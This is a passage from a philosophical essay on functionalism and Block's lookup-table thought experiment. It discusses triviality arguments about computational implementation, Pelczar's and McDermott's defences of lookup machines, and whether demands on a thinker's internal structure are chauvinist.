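Hilary Putnam and John Searle have each given an argument that would make even this distinction useless. Putnam claimed in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system open to outside influences implements every finite-state automaton. Searle claimed that the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word-processing program. If almost anything has any organisation we choose to find in it, then lookup tables and rocks both have the organisation of a thinker.

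Putnam's proof concerns an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. A rock is exposed to radiation and gravity from things that change all the time, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can call the physical states it passes through in the first minute after 12:00 s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on to s₇. We can then define a as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and b as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock passes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton passes through A and B.

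The grouping looks artificial, but Chalmers doesn't base his reply on that, because he doubts that natural and unnatural groupings can be objectively distinguished. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, adds that real computers have grouped states too, since the same computational state may consist of different electrical signals in different places.

Chalmers objects instead that Putnam's rock only happens to pass through the right states. *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a simpler example of the problem, a rock that warms by three degrees in the morning sun, one degree at a time. If we count its first and third temperatures as 0 and the others as 1, the rock seems to implement a NOT gate, a device that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output fed back in. But if the same rock were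 at its first temperature in the evening, it might well cool down, whereas a real NOT gate turns 0 into 1 at any time of day. So a system implements an automaton only if, for every rule of the automaton, it *would* move to the right next state if it were in the state the rule applies to, even if that rule never comes into play.

Chalmers at first thought this was enough, but in the 1996 paper he found a way around his own condition, at least for automata without inputs. Suppose the rock contains a dial and a clock that runs reliably through a series of states. While the dial is at 1, each clock reading stands for the state the automaton would have reached by then from its usual starting point. If the automaton has states it would never reach from there, other dial positions stand for runs that begin from those states. All the counterfactuals that the condition requires are now true, and as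 Sprevak remarks, we can supply a clock and a dial by putting a wristwatch inside the system.

Requiring the right inputs and outputs rules out the rock, which doesn't reply to anything, but not the lookup table, which gives exactly the right replies and whose record of inputs serves the same purpose as the clock. Godfrey-Smith's *Triviality arguments against functionalism* (2009) examines the general worry that a functional description of the mind either fits any complex system or only describes behaviour. The worry is justified for automata whose whole internal state is a single label.

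### How separate parts block the argument

The proof about records no longer works once the state has parts that affect one another. Chalmers considers an automaton with three components and tries to imitate it by giving each component its own record. If the records are p, q and r, input I turns them into pI, qI and rI. If the first component holds p but the other two hold different records, the first still becomes pI, because its next record doesn't depend on the others. In the automaton, the first component's next value normally does depend on the others, so pI would have to stand for different values on different occasions, which no pairing of records with values allows. The imitation fails the test for interaction because its parts can be changed separately but don't jointly determine what any of them becomes.

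To get around this, every component would have to record the contents of all three, so that each became pqrI. The pairing would then work, but the records would triple in length at every step. After a hundred steps, they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. Chalmers says that with as many components as a brain has, the machine would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second of simulated brain activity. He concludes that any physically possible system that implements a complex combinatorial-state automaton must have the right causal structure among its parts.

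This deals with rocks and walls. But Block's lookup table is not physically possible either, so a functionalist who takes it seriously can't dismiss the exploding machine for being too big to fit in the universe. Chalmers agrees that the machine's mere logical possibility is troubling, and thinks a better account would exclude it. He suggests requiring that a uniform causal mechanism lie behind each of the automaton's transitions, or that each part be causally relevant to what the system does, but he leaves the details open. The uniformity requirement seems promising, because the adding program uses the same procedure for 5 + 4 as for 8 + 9, whereas the exploding machine depends on an enormous list that pairs each possible record with a value.

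The exploding machine weakens the argument against the lookup table less than it might seem to. That argument relies on the claim that thought requires a network of interacting states, and the exploding machine shows only that a system might meet Chalmers's conditions without having the right network. Block's machines don't copy their whole state into each of their parts, so the example gives no reason to think they are organised like a thinker.

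### Objections to Chalmers's account

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton. A trace is the series of states that the automaton passes through on one run. Chalmers does not dispute that a rock can match a trace. He says that a videotape of his life could go through the same series of states as he does, but would not be a cognitive system, because it could not have gone differently. His argument is strong when applied to thought in Block's sense, because a thinker could have answered other questions, and a trace includes only the answers to the questions that were asked.

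Sprevak's main objection is that combinatorial-state automata are not general enough. Chalmers claims that any other kind of computing machine can be translated into one, including a Turing machine, which has a head that moves along a tape and reads and writes symbols. In the translation, the state of the head becomes one component and the squares of the tape become others, with nothing to show which is which. But computer scientists distinguish the data on the tape from the control in the head. A machine can have a simple head and a lot on the tape, or a complicated head and a sparse tape. Labels on the components could restore the distinction, but other kinds of machine would need different and sometimes incompatible labels. Sprevak also argues that the account fails to block the triviality arguments.

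His complaint about generality is serious for a general theory of implementation, but the definition of interaction doesn't need such a theory. It needs only states that someone could change separately and that together produce something. Still, the complaint is a reason to be careful about what we infer from a state having parts. The rules of a combinatorial-state automaton may make an output depend on the entire state in one step. So the machine that copies three digits into registers and then consults a 1,000-row table counts as one, just as the program that computes s does. To tell them apart, we have to check which states depend on which, and whether anything plays the role of s.

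Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement for Chalmers's account. Rescorla (2014), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, holds that a physical system implements a computational model if and only if the model describes it accurately, but like Chalmers he requires the system to move reliably from state to state as the model's instructions specify. *Computation in Context* (2024) finds no clear winner among the replies to Putnam and Searle, and proposes that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of regarding it that stands out in the context.

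Interaction similarly depends on someone choosing which physical conditions count as X and which as Y. The choice needs limits, as the pointer in the adding table shows. Researchers who intervene on neural networks also face a triviality result. But once someone has chosen X and Y, what happens when one of them changes is a matter of fact. In a running string searcher, the obvious candidates for X and Y are the record of the conversation and the latest remark, since anyone with access to the machine could change either without changing the other.

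## Whether a running lookup table already has interacting states

By this definition, a running string searcher has interacting states, since the effect of changing its record depends on the latest remark, and vice versa. The same is true of a tree searcher, with the active node in place of the record. So the argument against the lookup table must be that its interacting states are too few, or of the wrong kind, to be a network of beliefs and desires.

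### What changes as the machine runs

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson argue in *Four Challenges to Functionalism* that a lookup robot is, for the most part, static. As it runs, the only change is in which node of its tree is active. The next node still pairs the same inputs with the same responses as when the chip was made.

They compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe affects what the cook does next, but not what the sauce recipe contains. Thinking is different, they say, because what we think typically depends on the content of what we thought earlier.

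The shape that lets a sundial tell the time on Monday is also a major cause of its telling the time on Tuesday, so its maker need do nothing extra for Tuesday. The robot lacks even this connection between days. Its makers had to write Tuesday's responses separately, and although its chip lasts from one day to the next, different nodes govern each day's responses. Since a sundial doesn't think, this kind of connection can't be enough for thought. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson claim only that thought requires it, in a far more complex form that also involves what has happened to us and what we have thought about in the meantime.

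They also don't object to the makers having settled every response in advance. If determinism is true, the early universe settled all of our responses too, and they doubt that adding random fluctuations would make an irrational creature rational.

### A tree with seven nodes

Suppose someone types 0 or 1 on each of three turns, and a tree searcher replies each time with the total so far. The tree has one node for the first turn, two for the second and four for the third. Each node holds two replies, so the makers must write fourteen replies.

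| Node | Inputs so far | If the input is 0 | If the input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Reply 0, go to B | Reply 1, go to C |
| B | 0 | Reply 0, go to D | Reply 1, go to E |
| C | 1 | Reply 1, go to F | Reply 2, go to G |
| D | 0, 0 | Reply 0 | Reply 1 |
| E | 0, 1 | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
| F | 1, 0 | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
| G | 1, 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |

If the inputs are 0, 1, 1, the machine goes from A to B to E and replies 0, 1, 2. Suppose someone rewrites node B so that it replies 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. The same inputs then produce 0, 2, 2. The machine gives the total as 2, receives another 1, and gives the total as 2 again. The change affects the second reply in the four possible conversations that begin with 0, and no other reply, because nodes D and E are unchanged. To carry the mistake into the third reply, someone would have to rewrite those nodes as well.

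In a program that keeps a running total, an early mistake carries forward by itself. If someone raises the total from 0 to 1 after the first turn, the inputs 1 and 1 produce 2 and 3, because the program adds each input to the current total.

But someone could also interfere with the tree without rewriting anything, by moving the machine from node B to node C after the first turn. The inputs 1 and 1 would then lead to node G and produce 2 and 3, as in the program. So which node is active greatly affects what happens later, even though the contents of a node have no effect on later nodes. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson allow for this by saying that later nodes depend on earlier ones only in the "minimal sense" in which being active is part of a node's nature.

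### The workbook and the demon

Pelczar thinks this dependence is all that matters. Pelczar imagines that a computer has replaced your brain and controls your body by radio. It runs an Excel workbook with an enormous number of sheets, only one of which is open at a time. Each sheet has three columns. The first lists the possible states of your sense organs, the second gives a movement for each, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. At each moment the computer finds the incoming signals in the first column, sends out the movement beside them, and opens the next sheet. The cells are filled in so that your body does, and would do, whatever your brain would have made it do. The computer needs more than one sheet because a single sheet would always give the same output for the same input, so the body could never learn.

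Pelczar says that this machine does adapt. Its current dispositions depend on which sheet is open, and that depends on which sheets were open before and what signals arrived. He thinks the only potentially important difference Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson have identified between the workbook and a brain is that the workbook contains a representation, made in advance, of every set of dispositions it could have.

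Pelczar uses a thought experiment to argue that this difference doesn't matter. Suppose that before his birth a demon who could foresee everything wrote down all the dispositions his brain might ever have, each set on its own page of a notebook. This would not prevent him from having a mind. One could object that the notebook does nothing, whereas the sheets control the robot, so Pelczar changes the story. Now his brain can't move itself from one state to the next. The demon checks which states the brain has been in and what input it is receiving, turns to the right page, and puts the brain into the state described there. Many early modern philosophers thought that God brings about every change in the world in much the same way. They may have been wrong, but their theory doesn't imply that nobody has beliefs. Pelczar concludes that he would still have a mind, and he sees no appreciable difference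 between his brain in this story and the workbook.

The story does refute the simplest version of the active-node argument. The notebook's pages existed before Pelczar was born, and earlier pages did not cause the contents of later ones. If that were enough to rule out thought, Pelczar could not think in the story. Block also describes a machine whose programmers keep adding to its strings while it runs, without seeing what the judge types. This machine may use entries that did not exist when the conversation began, yet it is no better a candidate for thought than his original machine. So it can't matter very much when somebody wrote the entries.

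In the demon story, Pelczar still has a brain with many separate states. Suppose one is his belief that the rooster is crowing, and another is his belief that if it is crowing, the sun is about to rise. If someone removed the first belief and left the second, the demon would turn to a different page, and Pelczar would not conclude that the sun was about to rise. The demon causes the conclusion, but which conclusion he causes still depends on both beliefs. The workbook has no comparable set of separate states, only whichever sheet is open.

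### Selecting a state and producing one

A machine that only selects its states from tables can still have the kind of intermediate state that the adding program had, so selecting states rather than producing them does not by itself distinguish a table from a thinker. Suppose someone builds an adder from two tables. The first has 100 rows and gives the sum of a and b. The second has 190 rows and gives the answer for each combination of that sum with c. Somebody wrote down in advance every number this machine uses. Yet if anyone changed the sum from 5 to 8 before the second step, the answer would be right for the new sum whatever c was. People do long multiplication in a similar way, using products they learned by heart. The 1,000-row table has no such intermediate state because it looks up the answer from a, b and c in a single step.

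A lookup tree makes one selection a turn, which gives it a reply and a new position. An example from McDermott shows how little a position can do. A judge says that his name is Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it. An ordinary program could store the name in a register and use it whenever the judge asked. Changing the register to "Michio" would change only those replies. The exhaustive tree has no register. It has a separate subtree for each name the judge might give, though these subtrees could be otherwise identical. To make the machine call the judge Michio, someone would have to find the node in Michio's subtree that corresponds to the active one, and nothing in the machine connects the two. The tree's positions therefore follow one another but don't combine, because the tree has only one position at a time.

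Pelczar argues that the workbook can still reason. On his view, to believe that the rooster is crowing is to have a brain in a certain input-output state, S₁. Believing that if the rooster is crowing, the sun is about to rise is another state, S₂, and believing that the sun is about to rise is a third, S₃. Someone infers that the sun is about to rise only if S₃ depends on S₁ and S₂. The workbook, he says, has the same input-output states as a reasoner, and they depend on one another in the same way. Like a brain, it wouldn't contain anything that looked like sentences.

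Whether he is right depends on what an input-output state includes. Suppose it includes only how the machine would respond to its next input, which the second column of the open sheet gives. If someone rewrote that column so that the robot would deny that the rooster was crowing, but left the third column alone, the computer would still open the same sheet next, and the robot would still be ready to announce the sunrise. So S₃ doesn't depend on S₁, just as the replies in nodes D and E didn't depend on those in node B.

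Pelczar could say instead that an input-output state includes everything the machine would do from then on, whatever its inputs. Rewriting one column would then hardly affect S₁, because S₁ would involve a vast number of later sheets. But if S₁ and S₂ already include the robot's being ready to announce the sunrise a moment later, then S₃ is part of them, not a further state they cause. As Ryle argued about the brittle glass, a disposition doesn't cause the behaviour it consists in.

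Pelczar also allows functionalists of his kind to identify a belief with the internal condition that sustains a disposition, rather than with the disposition itself. In a brain, different beliefs might then be different conditions that act on one another. Such conditions are harder to find in the workbook. If every belief is the whole workbook with a certain sheet open, there is one condition and nothing for it to combine with. We could instead identify each belief with all the cells that hold replies about its subject, but someone could rewrite the cells about the rooster without changing any of the cells about the sunrise.

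### Turning a thinking program into a table

McDermott reaches a conclusion like Pelczar's with a different argument. He quotes the claim that a lookup tree's early states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones, and replies that their role differs "in detail" from that of states in a thinking program, but not in kind. He begins with a program that models Aunt Bertha accurately and, he assumes, has beliefs if she does. The program keeps a store of what she believes, including that her husband's name is Herb. At each turn it reads the judge's remark, uses the store to work out a reply, and updates the store.

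Software that speeds up programs often does some of their work before they run. McDermott takes this to an absurd extreme. Since there are finitely many possible remarks, the software can give the program a separate branch for each. Within a branch, the remark and the contents of the store are fixed, so the software can work out the reply in advance and replace the instructions for finding it with an instruction to print it. Once the software has done this for every turn, the program is a lookup table, a gigantic list of conditions on what the judge has typed so far, each paired with something to print. No step changes the program's output, and McDermott finds no plausible point at which the program would lose its mental states.

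Once the software has written every effect of the name Herb into the branches, the program no longer needs its store of beliefs, and the software discards it. McDermott calls this "behaviorist heaven", because a fact about what the program believes is now only a huge collection of facts about how it would behave. A functionalist who thinks that beliefs must act on one another can agree with this description and conclude that the beliefs are gone. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that nothing was lost, and Lewis's theory already allows for borderline cases.

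To work out the reply for a branch in advance, the software has to carry out the program's own operations on that remark and that store. If those operations would be thinking during the conversation, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be thinking beforehand. McDermott argues that a table of replies improvised by actors would only transmit the actors' thoughts, however long the delay before anyone used it. By the same reasoning, his table transmits the thoughts the program had while the software was preparing it.

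### The machinery that does the looking up

A physical lookup table also needs hardware to find its entries, and that hardware has many states that act on one another. julianrdcosta's *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* contrasts a multiplication table stored on a memory chip with a circuit that actually multiplies. The chip has a cell for each pair of digits. In one common layout, the first digit switches on one of ten row wires, the second switches on one of ten column wires, and the cell where they cross supplies the answer, which is 42 for 7 × 6. Switching on row 8 instead of row 7 would make the output 48 if column 6 were on, but 24 if column 3 were on. The row and column wires therefore interact between the input and the output.

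A tree searcher needs more machinery, because it has to compare the judge's remark with the stored ones, perhaps letter by letter, and keep its place in the tree. McDermott explains that on a chip, a register would hold a pattern of bits standing for the active node, and circuits would combine this pattern with the next input to produce a reply and a new pattern. A tree with 10^17,500 nodes needs a register of only about 58,000 bits, or seven kilobytes (McDermott's rougher figure is 50,000 bits), though the number of components in the circuits can grow exponentially with the number of bits. Someone could flip any one bit in the register without changing the others, and the result would depend on what the others were. So the active node, which looked like a single state, seems to have thousands of interacting parts.

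A functionalist can answer that these states concern only where an entry is stored and have nothing to do with multiplication. If someone refilled the memory chip with sums instead of products, the digits 7 and 6 would switch on the same two wires as before, but the chip would output 13. The same wires would switch on even if the cells held random numbers.

The multiplying circuit's intermediate states are different. In binary, 6 is 110, so the circuit finds 7 × 6 by adding 7 shifted one place, which is 14, to 7 shifted two places, which is 28. If someone changed the 14 to 16, the output would be 44. The 14 is itself a product, twice seven. The circuit stores no answers, so nobody could make it give sums by loading new ones. julianrdcosta estimates that the memory chip needs about 3,000 transistors and the multiplier about 1,500, so the difference doesn't come from the multiplier having more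 parts.

The bits in the tree searcher's register fail the same test. Together they encode the number of a node, and the engineers could number the nodes in any order, provided they built the circuits to match. Flipping one bit might take the machine from a conversation about the weather to one about opera. Renumbering the nodes would change where that flip leads without changing any reply in an ordinary conversation.

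Parts of a brain or computer can also work the same way whatever they are helping to represent. The circuit that adds two prices would add two rainfall figures in the same way. So the fact that a machine's hardware works this way cannot by itself show that the machine doesn't think. But a computer running the adding program also has s, the sum of a and b, which affects the answer because of what it is the sum of. Functionalists think that a person likewise has beliefs and desires as well as nerve cells. In a lookup table, we find nothing of this sort, only the address and the finished reply.

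The answer would fail if the engineers made the addresses meaningful. Suppose one group of bits always stood for the judge's name and another for the weather, and the circuits used each group in the same way whatever the rest of the register contained. Those groups would be separate states that combined to produce replies. McDermott is right that a diagram of the tree doesn't rule this out. He points out that any computer complex enough to model a person would almost certainly never repeat a state in an hour, so a diagram of everything it might do would also be a tree, even if its bits held facts about Aunt Bertha's husband. But a machine that used its bits this way would be a program with registers instead of one that looks up complete conversations, and McDermott himself insists that Block's machine must do without such shortcuts.

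### A table that keeps nothing

The direct table, which receives the whole conversation each turn, doesn't even have a changing position. Pelczar's point about the open sheet doesn't apply to it, because its dispositions never change. It resembles a workbook with a single sheet, except that it can give different replies to the same remark, since each key includes everything that came before. If someone swapped the transcript for a different one between turns, the table would continue the other conversation. Any memory is in the transcript, outside the table. We could count the transcript as part of the machine, but then the machine would keep a record of the conversation, as the string searcher does.

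The direct table keeps nothing between turns, but that alone doesn't rule out thinking. A woman who forgot each exchange as soon as it was over, and read the transcript from the beginning before every reply, could still notice within a single turn that the judge had contradicted himself, wonder why, and decide to tease him about it. Her earlier thoughts would cause her later ones, even though none of them lasted until the next turn. The direct table has no such train of thought within a turn, because it only finds the entry between receiving the key and giving the reply.

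### Tables that nobody could build

The comparison of the two multiplication devices comes from an argument about consciousness, not thought, that julianrdcosta published on a personal site. It replies to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who holds that no testable and informative theory of consciousness could count a large language model as conscious. Part of Hoel's case is that a lookup table with the same outputs could in principle replace the model. julianrdcosta objects that nobody could build the table. Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model, takes up about 40 gigabytes. It accepts up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,688. A table with an entry for every possible input would take up about 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes, roughly 10^9599 times what data centres covering every planet in the galaxy could store. So anything we actually meet that behaves like such a model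 must have some nontrivial internal structure.

Hoel replied below the post that the table only has to be definable, much as Block argued about his own machine. He wrote that if someone could describe a machine that would refute general relativity, physicists could not dismiss it as too big to build.

The calculation supports the conclusion that a physical system with this behaviour would not be a lookup table. The post's title suggests something different, that a large enough lookup table, once built, would contain much more than lookup. The calculation is good evidence that any fluent talker we meet works in some way other than lookup, but it gives us no reason to find more in Blockhead than we did before.

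Nontrivial structure is much weaker evidence that the talker thinks, since the multiplying circuit has it too. Block imagines a computer that mimics you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It would have an immense number of states that depended on one another, and it might avoid the memory explosion that makes the lookup table impossible. Block still thinks it would not be intelligent. He says that when it behaved as you do while doing philosophy, it would be computing the paths of particles.

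## Whether demands on internal structure are unfair to unfamiliar minds

Any requirement about how a thinker must work inside might exclude beings that think in ways we have never encountered. Philosophers use the term chauvinism for the mistake of denying minds to things that have them. *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) contrasts this with liberalism, the mistake of attributing minds to things that lack them. Functionalists accuse behaviourists of liberalism, because behaviourists consider only what a system does and would do. They call the theory that pain is a brain state chauvinist, because it excludes creatures without brains. But functionalists who require interacting internal states may be chauvinists too.

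### The argument from Martians

We can turn the charge of chauvinism into an argument against every demand of this kind:

1. A being could match us in everything it does and would do, and yet work quite differently inside.
2. It would be prejudice to deny that such a being has a mind because of how it works inside.
3. Therefore, no theory should make having a mind depend on how a being works inside.

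The philosopher Michael Dummett came close to this view in 1976. He wrote that if a Martian learned a human language, or a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, we could attribute implicit knowledge of the language to either "with as much right as to a human speaker", even if their internal mechanisms were entirely different from ours.

Block thinks Dummett is partly right. He imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as humans do. We write for their journals, they enjoy our films, and nobody doubts that they think. Then psychologists from both planets find that Martians and humans differ internally, as if engineers had made different choices in designing them. One engineer might build a machine that stores information as English sentences and reasons by rules that apply directly to English. Another might have the machine translate the sentences into an artificial language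 that makes their logic explicit, so that the rules can be simpler. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from such differences that the Martians don't think.

This supports the second premise only for differences of that sort. The fact that some internal differences don't matter doesn't show that none do. Block's psychologism needs to rule out only one kind of processing as a source of intelligent behaviour, the kind the lookup table uses, and this doesn't require minds to work in any particular way.

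An objector could say that even this is an illegitimate addition to what "intelligent" means. Some words do apply to things purely because of their inputs and outputs. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give the example of an amplifier in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*. A device is an amplifier if it turns inputs into correspondingly bigger outputs, however it does so. Block answers with a story about a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, waits for the second to respond, plays that response against the first, and so on. He got the method from a comic book. Once we know this, we no longer take his moves as evidence of intelligence, so our ordinary concept already allows that performance can mislead. (A behaviourist can reply that Jones would be exposed as soon as he had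 only one opponent, whereas nothing would expose a complete lookup table.)

Block also appeals to Hilary Putnam's suggestion that something can look like a typical member of a natural kind and yet not belong to it, because it differs scientifically from most of the things we have used the word for. One objection is that a being unlike us may lack intelligence in that sense, but we then lack what it calls "shmintelligence", and it is unclear why intelligence would be any better. Block replies that his argument relies on the lookup table's processing being too simple, not merely on its being different from ours.

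That reply is right, but it makes the comparison with natural kinds look unhelpful. If intelligence required processing information in the same scientific sense as humans do, the Martians might fail along with the lookup table. The table must instead fail because it lacks something that humans and Martians share. Block seems to accept this in a footnote, where he says that string searchers fail a minimal requirement for the word "intelligence" to apply. By that standard, humans would not be intelligent either if they turned out to work by searching strings. Few people would welcome this result, but it shows that the standard is not chauvinist, since humans could fail it too.

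### How much a theory can fairly demand

Block's reply protects his own view because that view only rules out some kinds of internal structure for a thinker. Functionalists who say every thinker must have interacting states go further, since they exclude anything without them. Block warns against this, and he doubts that all intelligent behaviour shares any one kind of processing beyond some minimal richness.

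Whether functionalists are being unfair depends on how much they demand. Pelczar arranges whole theories of mind by how much they demand. Behaviourism demands the least, then input-output functionalism, then functionalism of the kind that cares about a brain's internal wiring, and last organicism, on which only a biological organism can have a mind like ours. But functionalists who care about the wiring may demand more or less of it. His spectrum does not separate those demands, so we can add an order of our own, with the least strict first:

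| What a thinker must have | What this excludes | What it still admits |
|---|---|---|
| Some intermediate states | An idealised table that goes from input to reply in a single step | Tree searchers and almost any physical machine |
| Intermediate states that carry content and combine | All three designs of lookup table | Adding programs, Martians and people |
| States with the roles of belief, desire and the rest of folk psychology | Adding programs, and perhaps some very strange thinkers | Martians and people |
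| Human-like processing | Martians | People, and machines that process information as people do |

A state carries content in this sense if it stands for something and affects the result because of what it stands for. In the adding program, s stands for the sum of two digits, and it helps produce the right answer because it stands for that sum.

Requiring some intermediate states is hardly unfair to anyone, but it is too weak to distinguish thinking from table lookup. Even a multiplication table stored on a memory chip meets the requirement, because the chip's row and column wires come between the digits and the answer.

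A demand for human-like processing is chauvinist. Some functionalists define mental states by the causal relations that scientific psychology describes. If that means human psychology, their view implies that a Martian with a different psychology has no beliefs. Block imagines Martians designed to differ from us as much as possible. Their designers might have built in what we have to learn, used a great deal of memory to reduce computation, or given them many axioms and few rules of inference where we have the reverse. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson add that such a theory might deny that a being has a mind on the grounds that its internal processors are better than ours.

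The demand for the roles of folk psychology is much fairer. The Martians of Block's 1978 paper meet it, because he stipulates that they are roughly equivalent to us in the causal roles that commonsense psychology describes. The stipulation matters because if designers kept replacing computation with memory, they would eventually arrive at a lookup table, and we could no longer take it for granted that the Martians think. In Block's other story, both designs store information and apply rules to it, so two stored sentences can lead to a third in either of them.

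Folk psychology developed among humans and may not fit every thinker. A creature might have a single kind of state that plays part of the role of our beliefs and part of the role of our desires. Lewis allows for states that fill their roles imperfectly, which might or might not make this creature a borderline case. Block suggests that psychologists who studied creatures from many worlds might need families of belief-like and desire-like concepts. Their concepts would probably depend on which creatures they met first, and the status of many possible creatures would remain indeterminate. He thinks we can't yet tell whether such a universal psychology is possible.

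Functionalists can avoid most of this difficulty if they argue against the lookup table by requiring only that a thinker have states that carry content and combine. The table fails this weaker requirement, so they don't need to show that every thinker has beliefs and desires like ours. The imaginary creature would meet the requirement if one of its states could work with another to produce something further.

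The weaker demand is that a thinker have internal states that carry content about what it is discussing and combine with one another. It is hard to find a being to which this would be unfair, since it would have to talk as well as we do without such states. The clearest example is the lookup table, but whether the table thinks is the question at issue. Anyone who thinks the demand is unfair therefore needs an independent argument that the table has a mind.

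### Pelczar's causal and evolutionary arguments

In two such arguments, Pelczar concludes that cognitive properties, such as believing something or being intelligent, are input-output properties of the brain. A brain's input-output properties are the states of its sensory and motor neurons over time and how later motor states depend on earlier sensory states.

The first premise of the causal argument discussed earlier is that our cognitive features are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour we take as evidence of a mind. The second is that the brain's input-output features are primarily responsible for that behaviour. Pelczar extends both premises to dispositions, which he thinks are better evidence. For example, an atheist playing a believer on stage may behave exactly like a believer, but he is disposed to deny that God exists once he leaves the theatre.

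The first premise is doubtful because beliefs often affect behaviour through other beliefs. Pelczar calls the second uncontroversial, but a functionalist can dispute it too. When Anna reaches for an ice-cream cone, the immediate cause of her movement is the firing of some motor neurons in her brain, but nobody thinks this firing is her belief that there is ice cream within reach. The dependence of her motor neurons on her sensory neurons is a better candidate. But the wiring between them maintains that dependence, so the wiring seems at least as responsible for what she is disposed to do. Pelczar would say that the wiring affects her body only through the brain's inputs and outputs. That is true, but an engine also moves a car only by turning its wheels, and we don't conclude that the engine is the turning of the wheels.

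Pelczar's evolutionary argument has three premises, numbered 1, 2 and 4 here:

1. The primary evolved properties of our brains are cognitive properties.
2. The primary evolved properties of our brains are those in virtue of which they give our bodies advantageous dispositions to behave.
3. So our cognitive properties are those in virtue of which our brains give our bodies advantageous dispositions to behave.
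4. The properties in virtue of which our brains do this are their input-output properties.
5. So our cognitive properties are input-output properties of our brains.

Pelczar supports the first premise by saying that brains evolved to think, as lungs evolved to breathe. He means that natural selection favoured genes for building brains mainly because those brains had traits such as memory and the capacity to plan. A functionalist can agree that selection favoured these traits, but add that it did so because of what they led animals to do. Bats evolved echolocation because it helps them catch insects in the dark, but an animal with good enough eyes might catch just as many without it, so echolocation is not the same property as the ability to catch them. Planning may similarly be one of several ways to produce useful behaviour.

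The second premise needs a small correction because brains also evolved to control breathing, heartbeat and body temperature. Pelczar therefore restricts the first two premises to properties unrelated to such automatic functions, and a functionalist has no reason to object.

The argument goes wrong in its fourth premise, because the phrase "in virtue of which" has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, our brains give us useful dispositions in virtue of everything that contributes to them, including memory, planning and the wiring that makes these possible. The fourth premise is then false, since the wiring isn't an input-output property. In the narrow sense, only the last contribution counts, the one through which all the others affect the body. This makes the fourth premise true, but we lose our reason to accept the first two premises together, because memory and planning may contribute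 at an earlier stage.

Pelczar defends the fourth premise by pointing out that our bodies would have had the same dispositions if their wiring had been different but their input-output properties the same. Everyone who thinks Blockhead is possible already accepts this. It shows that behaviour like ours doesn't require wiring like ours, but leaves open whether thought does. The premise gets no further support from the fact that natural selection acts on behaviour, whatever mechanism in the brain produces it. No lookup brain was ever available for selection, and even if selection would favour two mechanisms equally, it wouldn't follow that both think. In a footnote about a different proposal, Block says that if intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and creatures can reply sensibly because they have that structure, then we should identify intelligence with the structure rather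 than with the capacity it explains.

Pelczar concedes that neither argument settles the matter if functionalists have a good reason to think the wiring is necessary. He rejects the reasons he has found, including the complaint that only the active node of a lookup tree changes. His most persuasive reply is about efficiency. Some say that a thinker must avoid the exponential growth in search that makes lookup impractical. Pelczar replies that warm-blooded animals regulate their temperature even though they use more energy to do it than cold-blooded ones. Similarly, if there were beings with our abilities and more efficient brains, they would be wrong to conclude that we don't think. He gives the same answer to the philosopher Jens Kipper, who holds that a system is intelligent to the extent that it relies on data compression, arguing that compression only saves resources.

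Pelczar is right that an efficiency requirement would be unfair, but states can combine inefficiently. If the adding program took a thousand years to add three digits, it would still compute s and then use it.

Pelczar also describes an operation meant to show that the inner workings don't matter. Suppose a part of your brain is in one state whenever you believe something and in another whenever you believe the opposite. A surgeon switches it to the other state and at the same time changes its connections, so that the switch makes no difference to the rest of your brain. Pelczar says your belief doesn't change. A functionalist can agree, because the new state, with its new connections, affects the rest of the brain exactly as the old one did. Only someone who identified the belief with a particular human mechanism would have to disagree.

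Pelczar's view is generous to Blockhead, but it offers little help with really unfamiliar minds. He imagines that we find an abandoned spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, with no bodies and no sign of what bodies they once controlled. Both their wiring and their input-output properties are radically unlike those of any brain we know. Pelczar admits that we could learn nothing definite from his theory about what these brains believe or want, because it lets us attribute beliefs to a brain only if that brain resembles one we already know has them. He sees this as a limitation he must accept to avoid the faults he finds in behaviourism and in Lewis's theory, which, unlike his, give a general account of what makes a state a belief.

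### The danger of admitting too much

An unfamiliar mind could easily meet the requirement that a thinker have internal states that carry content and combine, but so does an adding program. Meeting the requirement is therefore not enough to show that a machine thinks. This does not weaken the argument against the lookup table, which needs only the claim that anything without such states does not think.

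Block argues that adding more causal relations won't solve the problem. He supposes that a rich man gains control of the economy of Bolivia and manipulates it until its financial states, inputs and outputs are related just as his own mental states, inputs and outputs are. The man can use any economic quantities, however artificial. If the right pattern of relations is enough for having beliefs, the economy now has his beliefs. Block thinks it does not, and he treats this as one of the few fixed points in the subject.

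One obvious remedy is to specify the kinds of inputs and outputs a mind must have, but this brings back chauvinism. Requiring outputs to be movements of arms and legs excludes intelligent creatures shaped like snakes, and requiring nerve impulses excludes machines. Block also imagines a person so badly burned that his best way to communicate is to alter his brain waves in Morse code. Block doubts that any description of inputs and outputs is specific enough to exclude the economy and general enough to include everyone who thinks.

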